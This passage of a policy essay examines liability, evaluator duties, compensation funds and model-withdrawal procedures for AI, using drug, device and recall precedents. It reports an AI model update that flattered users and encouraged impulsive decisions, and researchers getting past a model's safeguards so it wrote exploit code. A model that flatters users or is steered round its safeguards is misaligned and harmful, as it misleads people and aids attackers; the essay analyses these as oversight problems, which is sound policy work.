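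Device makers' protection from lawsuits has limits. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules. In 1996 the court also refused to give the same protection to devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones, without a full safety review. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices that way and fully approved only 32. The protection therefore depends on how thorough the review is, and by that standard a 30-day evaluation of an AI model would give its developer little protection.

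A year later, the US Supreme Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, had lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan, which entered an artery and caused gangrene. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug directly into a vein, even though using a drip almost eliminates the risk. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval was a complete defence, but six justices disagreed.

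Part of the difference is that Congress expressly barred state requirements for devices but not for drugs. But the majority also reasoned that, after approval, a drug company can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA, and that it knows more about its product than an agency that has to monitor 11,000 drugs. There had been at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s, and the trial court found that the FDA had paid only passing attention to the method of injection.

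An AI developer is in a similar position to Wyeth. It can see how people use its model and can usually add a safeguard within days, while the evaluators may have moved on to the next model. If passing the test protected the developer from lawsuits regardless of what it learned later, the developer would lose a financial reason to act on what it learned.

### Michigan's shield

Michigan gave drug makers more protection than any other state. From 1995, nobody there could sue over an FDA-approved drug unless the company had bribed officials or deliberately misled the agency in a way that affected the approval. The law was meant to attract drug companies, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court won't hear drugmaker immunity challenge* (2011). Supporters also argued that lawsuits discouraged research and raised insurance premiums.

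The fraud exception proved nearly useless. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could generally rely on it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The shield also blocked a claim by the state government. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for about $20 million that Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, had spent on the painkiller Vioxx, claiming that Merck had misrepresented the drug's safety. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled for Merck in *Attorney General v Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (2011), and the state's highest court declined to hear an appeal. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024) lists other victims who got nothing, including Michigan men who grew breasts after taking the antipsychotic Risperdal and could not share in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

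Michigan's repeal of the legal shield for drug makers took effect in February 2024. The repeal's sponsor, Jeff Irwin, complained in the State of Michigan's *Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) that no other state had denied its residents justice in this way. Drug makers there still have some protection. According to JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity*, courts presume that a company is not liable until the victim proves otherwise, and the law limits damages for pain and suffering.

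Nobody can tell from this history whether the shield made drugs more dangerous, because companies sold the same drugs in 49 other states where patients could sue, so their reasons to be careful barely changed. Michigan's residents lost compensation, and the state gained little in return. Pfizer, for example, announced in 2007 that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor, though as part of wider cuts. A national shield for AI developers could do more damage, because there would be no other states where the risk of being sued gave developers a reason to be careful.

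### How a shield changes a developer's sums

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on better monitoring of its model, which would cut the chance of a $5 billion harm from 1% to 0.6%. The expected harm would fall from $50 million to $30 million, so the monitoring is worth twice its price. But a developer that thinks only about money will count only the part of the harm it would have to pay for.

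| Rule | Expected payout without the precaution | Expected payout with it | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Liability capped at $1 billion | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | No |
| Complete shield | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The developer breaks even on the precaution with a liability cap of $2.5 billion, because 0.4% of that is $10 million. A company worth less than $2.5 billion will make the same choice as one with a lower cap, because bankruptcy limits its losses. If victims have less than an even chance of proving their case, the precaution costs the developer more than it saves, even without a cap.

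A negligence rule would give the developer an even stronger reason to buy the monitoring, provided that a court would later find it careless to have skipped it. The developer would spend $10 million to avoid an expected payout of $50 million. Victims would bear the $30 million of expected harm that remained despite the monitoring.

A shield can have a similar effect if the regulator makes the monitoring a condition of the pass. This works only for precautions the regulator has thought of, and the developer will usually know of others. A cap that sounds enormous can remove the reason to buy a worthwhile precaution, although real developers also worry about their customers and reputation, and nobody can estimate these probabilities so precisely.

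### The case for a shield

The best argument for a compliance defence is that it avoids regulating the same decision twice. A regulator can weigh a model's benefits against its risks, while a jury hears about the harm to one victim. Suppose the regulator tells a developer to delay a security fix for a week because releasing it sooner would reveal the flaw to attackers. It would be unfair for a jury to punish the developer for that delay. Justice Stephen Breyer allowed for something like this in Levine's case, writing that the FDA might lawfully decide that a particular label should be a maximum as well as a minimum. But this argument supports protecting specific decisions made with full information, and a pass covers far more. It would be odd to protect a developer from claims over a danger that the pass statement lists as untested.

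Each state can also reach its own conclusion about liability for the same model, and a developer that cannot predict its liability may keep a useful product off the market. Breyer noted the claim that lawsuits sometimes raise a drug's price beyond what patients can afford.

Liability shields can also give companies a reason to submit to testing. That is a serious argument for them in a voluntary scheme, but under a mandate developers have to let evaluators in anyway, so legislators would be offering protection in return for something the law already requires. A mandate can't easily compel candour, though. A developer may hesitate to tell evaluators about a worrying internal result if a victim's lawyer will use the disclosure in court. A narrow rule could help by providing that the disclosure itself is not an admission of fault, while still letting victims use the underlying facts.

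### The breast implants that TÜV certified

If a developer goes bankrupt, the evaluator may be the only company left to sue. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants around the world. To sell them in Europe it needed the CE mark, and European law required an outside certifier to check its design and quality controls first. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP then filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel, which it hid whenever the auditors came. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP, la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. The fraud came to light in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. AP reported that women with the implants turned to TÜV for compensation.

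In 2017, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records. But once there are signs that a device may break the rules, the certifier must do everything necessary to meet its obligations, as Wery (2017) explained in *Dispositif médical non conforme*. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages, and the patient lost her case later that year.

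French courts took longer and ended up stricter. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant 3,000 euros. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, annulled that decision in 2018. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the high court faulted the appeal judges for not asking whether PIP's accounts would have exposed the fraud.

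In 2021 the Aix court answered that question in a separate case. For years PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it was making. Anyone who compared its gel purchases with its implant production would have had grounds for a surprise visit, which would have uncovered the hidden gel. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the court accepted 13,456 claims and confirmed a provisional 3,000 euros for each woman's anxiety. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the first full assessments, for a group of 13 women, averaged 16,555 euros.

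An appeal court in Paris also found TÜV liable in 2021, but only from September 2006. The Cour de cassation upheld the core of that decision in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) but rejected the date as contradictory, since records showed PIP had bought no authorised gel in 2004. The judges also criticised auditors at TÜV's French subsidiary, who had played down the faults they found and grown steadily closer to PIP. People outside Europe could also claim, because they too had relied on the CE mark, which exists to assure people of strict checks. The latest rulings from the same court, in January and June 2024, again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

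The French courts expected TÜV to notice that two figures in the manufacturer's own records did not match, but not to detect every fraud. An AI evaluator could make a similar check by comparing the model it tested with the one on sale, or by comparing the developer's account of how the model was trained with the developer's computing bills.

### Whether liability makes evaluators careful or drives them out

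The PIP case does not settle this. The number of European medical device certifiers fell from about 80 in the early 2010s to about 20 when stricter rules took effect in 2021, and manufacturers had to queue. But the number fell mainly because certifiers had to requalify under the new rules. Surprise inspections also became compulsory, so any improvement in certifiers' work may come more from regulation than from fear of lawsuits. The French medical journal Prescrire still considers judges essential for making manufacturers and certifiers face their responsibilities.

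Better evidence comes from companies that supply materials for implants. Around 1990 a jaw implant made by a small company, Vitek, failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. Congress limited material suppliers' liability in 1998.

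Like DuPont, an AI evaluator earns a small fee from a product that could do enormous harm. In the earlier example, 0.2% of reviews let a dangerous model through, and each review cost about $1.5 million. If every such miss led to a $5 billion harm and the evaluator owed all of it, its expected liability would be $10 million per review. Most misses would do less harm, and many would involve no negligence, but few evaluators would take the work if they had to pay for all the harm that followed a miss.

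Complete immunity would go too far the other way. As a compromise, Germany limits what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence to 16 million euros, raised from 4 million after the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, but sets no limit for gross negligence. American law usually protects government evaluators when they exercise judgement, and *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) suggests where to draw a similar line for them. A family whose baby had caught polio from an approved vaccine accused officials of licensing it without the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to skip a step the law requires.

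Under the same principle, AI evaluators could owe compensation for skipping required tests, misreporting results or ignoring warning signs, but not for missing a danger in a properly conducted test. This also matches how people seem to judge failures, forgiving error more readily than bad faith.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Lawsuits are slow, as the women with PIP implants found. A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, after parents sued the makers of whooping cough vaccine in the early 1980s, prices rose steeply and several companies stopped production. A tax on vaccines funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. If a listed injury follows a vaccine within a set time, the programme presumes that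 the vaccine caused it. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people.

In exchange, manufacturers got strong protection from lawsuits. Victims have to apply to the programme before they can sue, and in 2011 the Supreme Court barred claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Critics say that many cases take years and that government lawyers contest them too hard. The $250,000 limit for pain and suffering, set in 1986, had not changed by 2025. If it had kept up with prices, it would have been more than $700,000.

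COVID-19 vaccines came under a separate and much less generous American programme, which pays nothing for pain and suffering and gives people only a year to apply. By 2025 it had compensated a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims. A fund like this, which takes away people's right to sue and gives them almost nothing in return, is likely to anger them more than having no fund. Victims may have a better route in Germany, where a court held the federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims in December (Euronews, *German court says federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims*, 2026).

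A list of presumed injuries would work poorly for AI, because the harm could be anything from a stolen bank balance to a blackout. A fund could instead base payments on events, and pay quickly once an independent investigator finds that a tested model probably contributed to a disaster.

### Insurance and harms too large to pay for

Insurance can let a company pay an annual premium instead of bearing the full cost of a disaster, and insurers have reasons to reward careful customers. But insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, and there have been few large losses involving AI. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Even when a company is insured, its policy may not compensate every victim. PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to cancel its cover because PIP had lied about the gel in its implants, according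 to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP, l'assureur Allianz condamné à indemniser 29 patientes*. A court ordered Allianz to compensate patients, but only those who had received their implants in France or Monaco.

The American nuclear industry shares the cost of accidents too large for any single company to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors contribute too, up to about $166 million for each reactor. The total available is roughly $16 billion, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about costs above that. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Critics call the limit a hidden subsidy, and they have a point, since in 2023 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster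 at more than $150 billion. Japan had set no limit on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, so the state had to support it.

A shared fund for AI could weaken the incentive that liability provides, because a careless developer would pass most of the cost to its rivals. The developer whose model did the harm should therefore pay the first part of the bill. Suppose six developers face the $5 billion harm in the earlier example. The one responsible pays the first $3 billion, and the other five pay $400 million each. The precaution then costs the developer $10 million and saves it $12 million in expected payouts, so it is still worth buying. The other five also have a reason to complain about a reckless rival, because they share the bill.

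Requiring $3 billion from every developer would leave frontier AI to the richest companies, since few start-ups could provide that much. But the requirement could grow with each stage of release, because a model with a few hundred vetted users can usually do less harm than one open to the public.

### Proposals that link liability to testing

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have created something close to a Michigan shield. Private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Because certification was voluntary, the defence had to be attractive enough to persuade developers to apply. But if developers can also choose their certifier, they can get that protection from whichever one is least demanding, much as bond issuers shopped for favourable ratings.

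Other state proposals differ widely. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would protect a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. The bill requires even less of developers than SB 813, because no outsider has to test the model. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would instead make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. California has passed a law that stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

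In September 2026, US senators discussed a duty of care for developers of the most advanced AI models. Companies would have to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The senators had not published a text. The plan would also have overridden state AI laws. If it let only the government enforce the duty and blocked victims' claims in state courts, it would protect developers from liability to victims, even though it was called a duty of care.

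Some Democrats instead want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would do this. The SAFE AI Act, another draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems to cover an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network on its own, but perhaps not a criminal who uses a model to do so.

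The European Union has gone furthest with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data without proving fault, and there is no overall cap on compensation. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, they will presume that the product was defective. Passing a test is not in itself a defence. A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

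The directive would help the patients in the Model Q example but not the hospitals, because only individuals can claim under it. Model Q's pass statement included a warning that other ways past the biological safeguards probably existed, so the developer would find it hard to argue in court that such a weakness was undiscoverable. This gives developers a reason to press evaluators for a reassuring statement or none at all, which is another reason for evaluators to write the statement themselves. The law should also provide that a recorded doubt does not by itself prove negligence.

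### A rule for tested models

The evidence favours a narrow compliance defence, some liability for evaluators and a fund behind both.

| Who | What they owe | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compensation for harm done by a defective model, even if it passed | None, with compulsory insurance or reserves that grow with each stage of release |
| Evaluator | Compensation for required steps it skipped or results it misreported | A fixed sum, insured through the testing levy, with no limit for fraud or recklessness |
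| Shared fund | Quick first payments to victims, and costs the developer cannot meet | A set contribution from each developer after a disaster |

A developer could still use its test record as evidence of care where care is relevant, and it would have a full defence when it followed a specific instruction from the regulator. To use that defence, it should have to prove that it told the regulator everything important it knew. Michigan instead made patients prove fraud, though they had no access to the company's files. The defence should end once the developer has learned of a new danger and had a reasonable time to act.

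Requiring insurance will make some models more expensive and delay a few. The insurance may also be impossible to buy at first, in which case the government might have to sell it, as the United States did to cover airlines against terrorism after September 2001. Taxpayers would then carry part of the risk, and officials would have one more reason to play down a failure. The government's share should therefore shrink on a fixed timetable as private insurers gain experience.

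## Watching released models and withdrawing them

Liability gives a developer a reason to act on a danger it learns about after release, but someone has to notice the danger first, and the developer may disagree about how serious it is. A regulator therefore needs information about how released models behave and the power to restrict them. American drug regulation was strict before approval but weak afterwards, as the case of the painkiller Vioxx showed.

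### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's Vioxx in May 1999. The drug appealed mainly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. To confirm this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients, half on a high dose of Vioxx and half on an older drug, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had fewer stomach problems but more heart attacks (0.5% against 0.1%), according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

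Merck argued that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002. Merck marketed Vioxx aggressively during those 22 months, as Senator Charles Grassley (2004) complained at a hearing. Most of the delay was spent negotiating with Merck, because the FDA could refuse a new drug but could not dictate the label of one already on sale. FDA official Sandra Kweder said that the talks began in February 2001 and that each side rejected many of the other's proposals, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. FDA scientist David Graham (2004), in *Testimony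 of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told senators that the new label left the heart risk out of its "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another of its trials, against a placebo, found that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005). *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests the worldwide total could be 1.3 million. That figure comes from applying the trial's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. It is probably too high, because patients in the trial took the drug for up to three years and many users took it for much less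 time.

### The 2007 drug safety law

After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review its safety system. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, rejected the idea that a withdrawal shows someone was wrong to approve the drug. It criticized what happened after approval. The FDA had no clear power to enforce its requirements and relied on negotiation, and the staff who monitored drugs on sale had no formal authority to act on what they found. The report also concluded that the credibility of the agency and the industry had "become seriously diminished", according to MDedge's *Report Faults FDA for Lack Of Postmarketing Focus*. The drug industry's lobby said it was a mistake to think the system was seriously flawed, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

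Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, the same law that made companies post trial results. The FDA can now order safety studies after approval, restrict how a drug is distributed, and fine companies that don't comply. It can also order a new warning. Discussions over the Vioxx warning took 14 months. Now a company has 30 days to propose wording or object, and discussions normally last no more than another 30 days before the FDA can impose its own text.

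Congress also told the FDA to build a monitoring system using the health records of 100 million people. Until then the agency had relied mainly on doctors and patients to report side effects, and they probably fail to report more than 90% of serious ones. Voluntary reports are especially poor at revealing when a drug causes extra cases of a common condition, because people have little reason to suspect a drug when, for example, a 65-year-old has a heart attack. The new system, Sentinel, lets the FDA compare users of one drug with similar people who take another. In 2015 Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg called the idea "a vision not realized", and the full system opened only in 2016.

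AI has the same problem with common harms. Hospitals already suffer cyberattacks, and a model could make them 20% more frequent without any single attack looking unusual.

The Vioxx case gives some support to the hypothesis that concealment damages trust more than error does. The senators were angrier about the 22 months than about the original approval. But if the drug caused close to the number of heart attacks Graham estimated, confidence in the FDA would have suffered even if Merck had been completely open.

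### Takata and Peloton

The Japanese company Takata made airbags whose propellant could degrade in heat and humidity. When one of these airbags went off, its metal casing could burst and throw fragments at the driver. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008. The next year, a teenager in Oklahoma died in a Honda that the recall hadn't covered, and Honda recalled more cars. The American road safety agency opened an inquiry in late 2009 and closed it six months later, relying largely on what the companies had told it.

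Takata didn't accept until 2015 that its airbags were defective in tens of millions of American cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that it had given carmakers false test data for years. Its airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States. No regulator had approved the cars before sale, because American carmakers certify their own, but the case is still a warning about recalls that grow a little at a time. Owners who had been told their cars were safe later learned otherwise, and millions of cars were still unrepaired more than a decade after the first recall.

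In 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission knew about the danger of Peloton's Tread+ treadmill but could not easily warn the public. Peloton had disclosed in March that a child had died in an accident involving the machine. Under a provision known as section 6(b), the commission must normally give a company 15 days to comment before it names a product, and the company can go to court to block the disclosure. The commission can shorten the wait if it finds that public safety requires this. It did so, and on 17 April it told families with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill, citing 39 incidents.

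Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", and for 18 days parents had to choose whether to believe the company or the government agency. On 5 May Peloton recalled about 125,000 machines, and its chief executive apologised for the first response. In 2023 the company paid a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting the danger too late. An AI regulator with a similar duty to consult would probably face the same delay, and a model can cause much more harm in 15 days than a treadmill can.

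### Recalls and confidence

Experiments suggest that a prompt recall helps a company's reputation. George Siomkos and Gary Kurzbard (1994) described a harmful product to consumers and varied how the company responded. When the company recalled the product voluntarily, people saw less danger in its products and were more willing to buy from it again than when it denied the problem or waited for a recall order.

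Investors are less forgiving. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) found that a company's share price fell further when it recalled a consumer product early than when it waited, perhaps because investors took an early recall as a sign of large losses. Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017) studied car defects already under investigation and found instead that investors punished delay. Both studies may be right, since an unexpected recall is bad news, but waiting makes things worse once people know about a problem. Either way, a developer may hesitate to be the first to withdraw a model, so a mandate can't rely on voluntary withdrawals.

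A recall can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that after a wave of recalls of toys containing lead in 2007, Christmas sales of toys for small children fell by about a quarter even at manufacturers with no recalls. Almost all this research concerns companies rather than regulators. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause, which most people called a responsible decision, is still the best evidence that a regulator can stop a product quickly without losing much trust.

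### How withdrawing a model differs

Most frontier models run on their developer's computers or a cloud company's, and users reach them over the internet. The developer can change or switch off such a model for everyone within hours, which is faster than any drug company could remove a medicine from people's homes.

Withdrawing a model quickly cuts off the criminal who is misusing it, but also the hospital that uses it to sort test results. Other companies may have built products on the model and have nothing to put in its place. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run their own copy, nobody can withdraw it. A regulator can ask websites to stop hosting the files, but existing copies will keep working.

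OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how quickly a developer can act. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

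The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive flattery and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this decision "the wrong call". One likely cause of the flattery was that the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. The user trial measured success in much the same way, so it was unlikely to reveal the fault.

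No law required OpenAI to have the update tested by anyone else, so this wasn't a failure of mandatory testing. Mandatory testing might have missed the problem too, since the company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and regulators tend to exempt small changes. The quick recovery depended on three things that a regulator can require: close monitoring in the first days, a partial fix that was ready before the full one, and an older version to restore.

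### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's models, described earlier as a political use of government power, also forced the first withdrawal of a frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable was public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. If so, Fable had in effect passed a pre-release test, though no law defined what passing meant.

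The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order on the evening of 12 June. It imposed a licence requirement for foreign users. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it blocked all users.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says both uses were new and notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal framework plausible, at least for the model's weights and perhaps for dangerous answers. The Harvard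 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because a user who sends Fable a question never sees the technology behind it. Legion, a small legal technology company that depended on Fable, sued the government over the order, claiming that every day without the model threatened its survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

The government did not publish the order, but the press obtained a copy a few days later. Lutnick wrote of a risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain which uses worried him. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon, although press reports said the company never learned the reason. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had it find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

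The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its own tests, every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it. Neither side has published enough to settle whether the company got a fair chance to fix the problem first.

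Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once their security concerns had been addressed, according to Fortune (2026). They published no test for deciding when that had happened. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Of these promises, only the one to look for security risks has much to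 do with the reported flaw.

A fast shutdown on incomplete evidence can be the right decision. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, losing Fable for a few days would have done little harm by comparison. But the order lasted nearly three weeks and also covered Mythos, whose few users the company had already vetted. The head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that no other department had needed to review the order. He said CAISI was the source of the government's risk assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. The withdrawal was quick and the return was gradual, but the episode was otherwise a poor model for a testing regime.

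The public did not obviously hold this against the government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that in a poll taken during the shutdown, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether AI models are safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither. There was no earlier poll to show whether trust had changed, and nobody had been hurt. Foreign governments may matter more in the long run. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut down models a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI.

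### A withdrawal procedure

Most Americans would accept a power to withdraw models. The AI Policy Institute's June survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters in both parties wanted the most powerful systems built only if people can shut them down. Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether the company could have fixed the problem first, who could restore access, and by what criteria. The law should set out a procedure that answers all of these questions before anyone needs to use it.

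| Step | Rule | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One office receives warnings from developers, customers and researchers at any hour. | Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, who does not oversee AI testing. |
| Threshold | The regulator publishes a severity scale and the response to each level. | There was no scale. |
| Order | A named official signs a pause with written reasons. It lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. | The commerce secretary signed an order with no end date. |
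| Response | The developer gets 24 hours to fix the problem or object, unless serious harm is under way. | The two sides disagree about this. |
| First restriction | The regulator starts with the narrowest measure that removes the danger. | Both models went off for everyone. |
| Notice | Users learn what is wrong, how long the pause may last and what they can use instead. | Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening but could give no date for a return. |
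| Return | An evaluator tests the repair, and the regulator decides within ten days. | The company and officials negotiated privately. |

The 14 days, 24 hours and ten days are judgements, and a regulator should revise them after the first few cases.

The reporting office needs evidence beyond complaints. Evaluators should repeat some of their tests on the model as people use it, in case an update has weakened it. Investigators of cyberattacks could record which AI models the attackers used, so that the regulator could compare rates between models, as Sentinel does with drugs.

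**Thresholds.** Any threshold trades false alarms against slow responses. Suppose a regulator normally confirms five successful bypasses of a model's safeguards a month, and the bypasses occur independently. The figures below follow from the Poisson distribution, which describes how such counts vary by chance.

| Reports in a month that trigger action | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of action in a given month if the rate doubles | If it triples |
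|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57% | 67% | 96% |
| 12 | 6% | 30% | 82% |

A regulator could use both thresholds, starting an urgent review at nine reports and restricting the model at 12. A review started by a false alarm would do little harm. Real reports will cluster, especially after press coverage, so the regulator would need to adjust the thresholds with experience. One confirmed attack on a power grid should be enough to restrict the model.

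Bypasses also differ in seriousness. After the June shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on these criteria, at least going by Anthropic's evidence. The criteria seem sensible, but developers are drafting the scale, and the regulator should set the severity levels itself.

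The people who cleared a model have a reason to defend that decision. The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, was among the last major authorities to ground it. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), an audit for Congress, found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about drugs already on sale. A separate team should therefore monitor each released model and be able to order a short pause in its use without approval from the officials who cleared it.

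**Partial restrictions.** A regulator can often remove a danger without withdrawing the model. The developer might block one kind of request, take away a tool such as web access, or limit the model to vetted users. When Fable's filters blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Developers should have to keep the last version that passed its tests available as a fallback. This uses computing power, but leaving hospitals with no model would be far worse. Some users will still object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

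A repaired model should return in stages, first to users who defend important systems and then to everyone. The regulator should publish the cause of the failure, the repair and the results of the new test. It should not require unrelated promises from the developer as a condition of the model's return, because people may then suspect that safety was a pretext for withdrawing it.

None of this works once a model's weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them should first spend a few months offering the model only through its own computers. The regulator should also set a higher standard for publication, because published weights can't be withdrawn. These requirements will slow down researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and they are hard to justify for models well below the frontier.

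Developers should also have to practise restricting their models. Before release, each developer could show the regulator that it can restrict a model by function, customer and country, and how long each restriction takes. Such an exercise in May 2026 would have shown officials that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, and that an order aimed at foreigners would therefore cut off Americans too.

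## Investigating a failure and changing the rules

After a regulator restricts a dangerous model, people will want to know how the model passed its tests. The regulator is poorly suited to investigate because it approved the model, and so are the developer and evaluator because they may face lawsuits. Many governments assign air crash investigations to a separate body that had no part in approving the aircraft.

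### How air-accident investigation works

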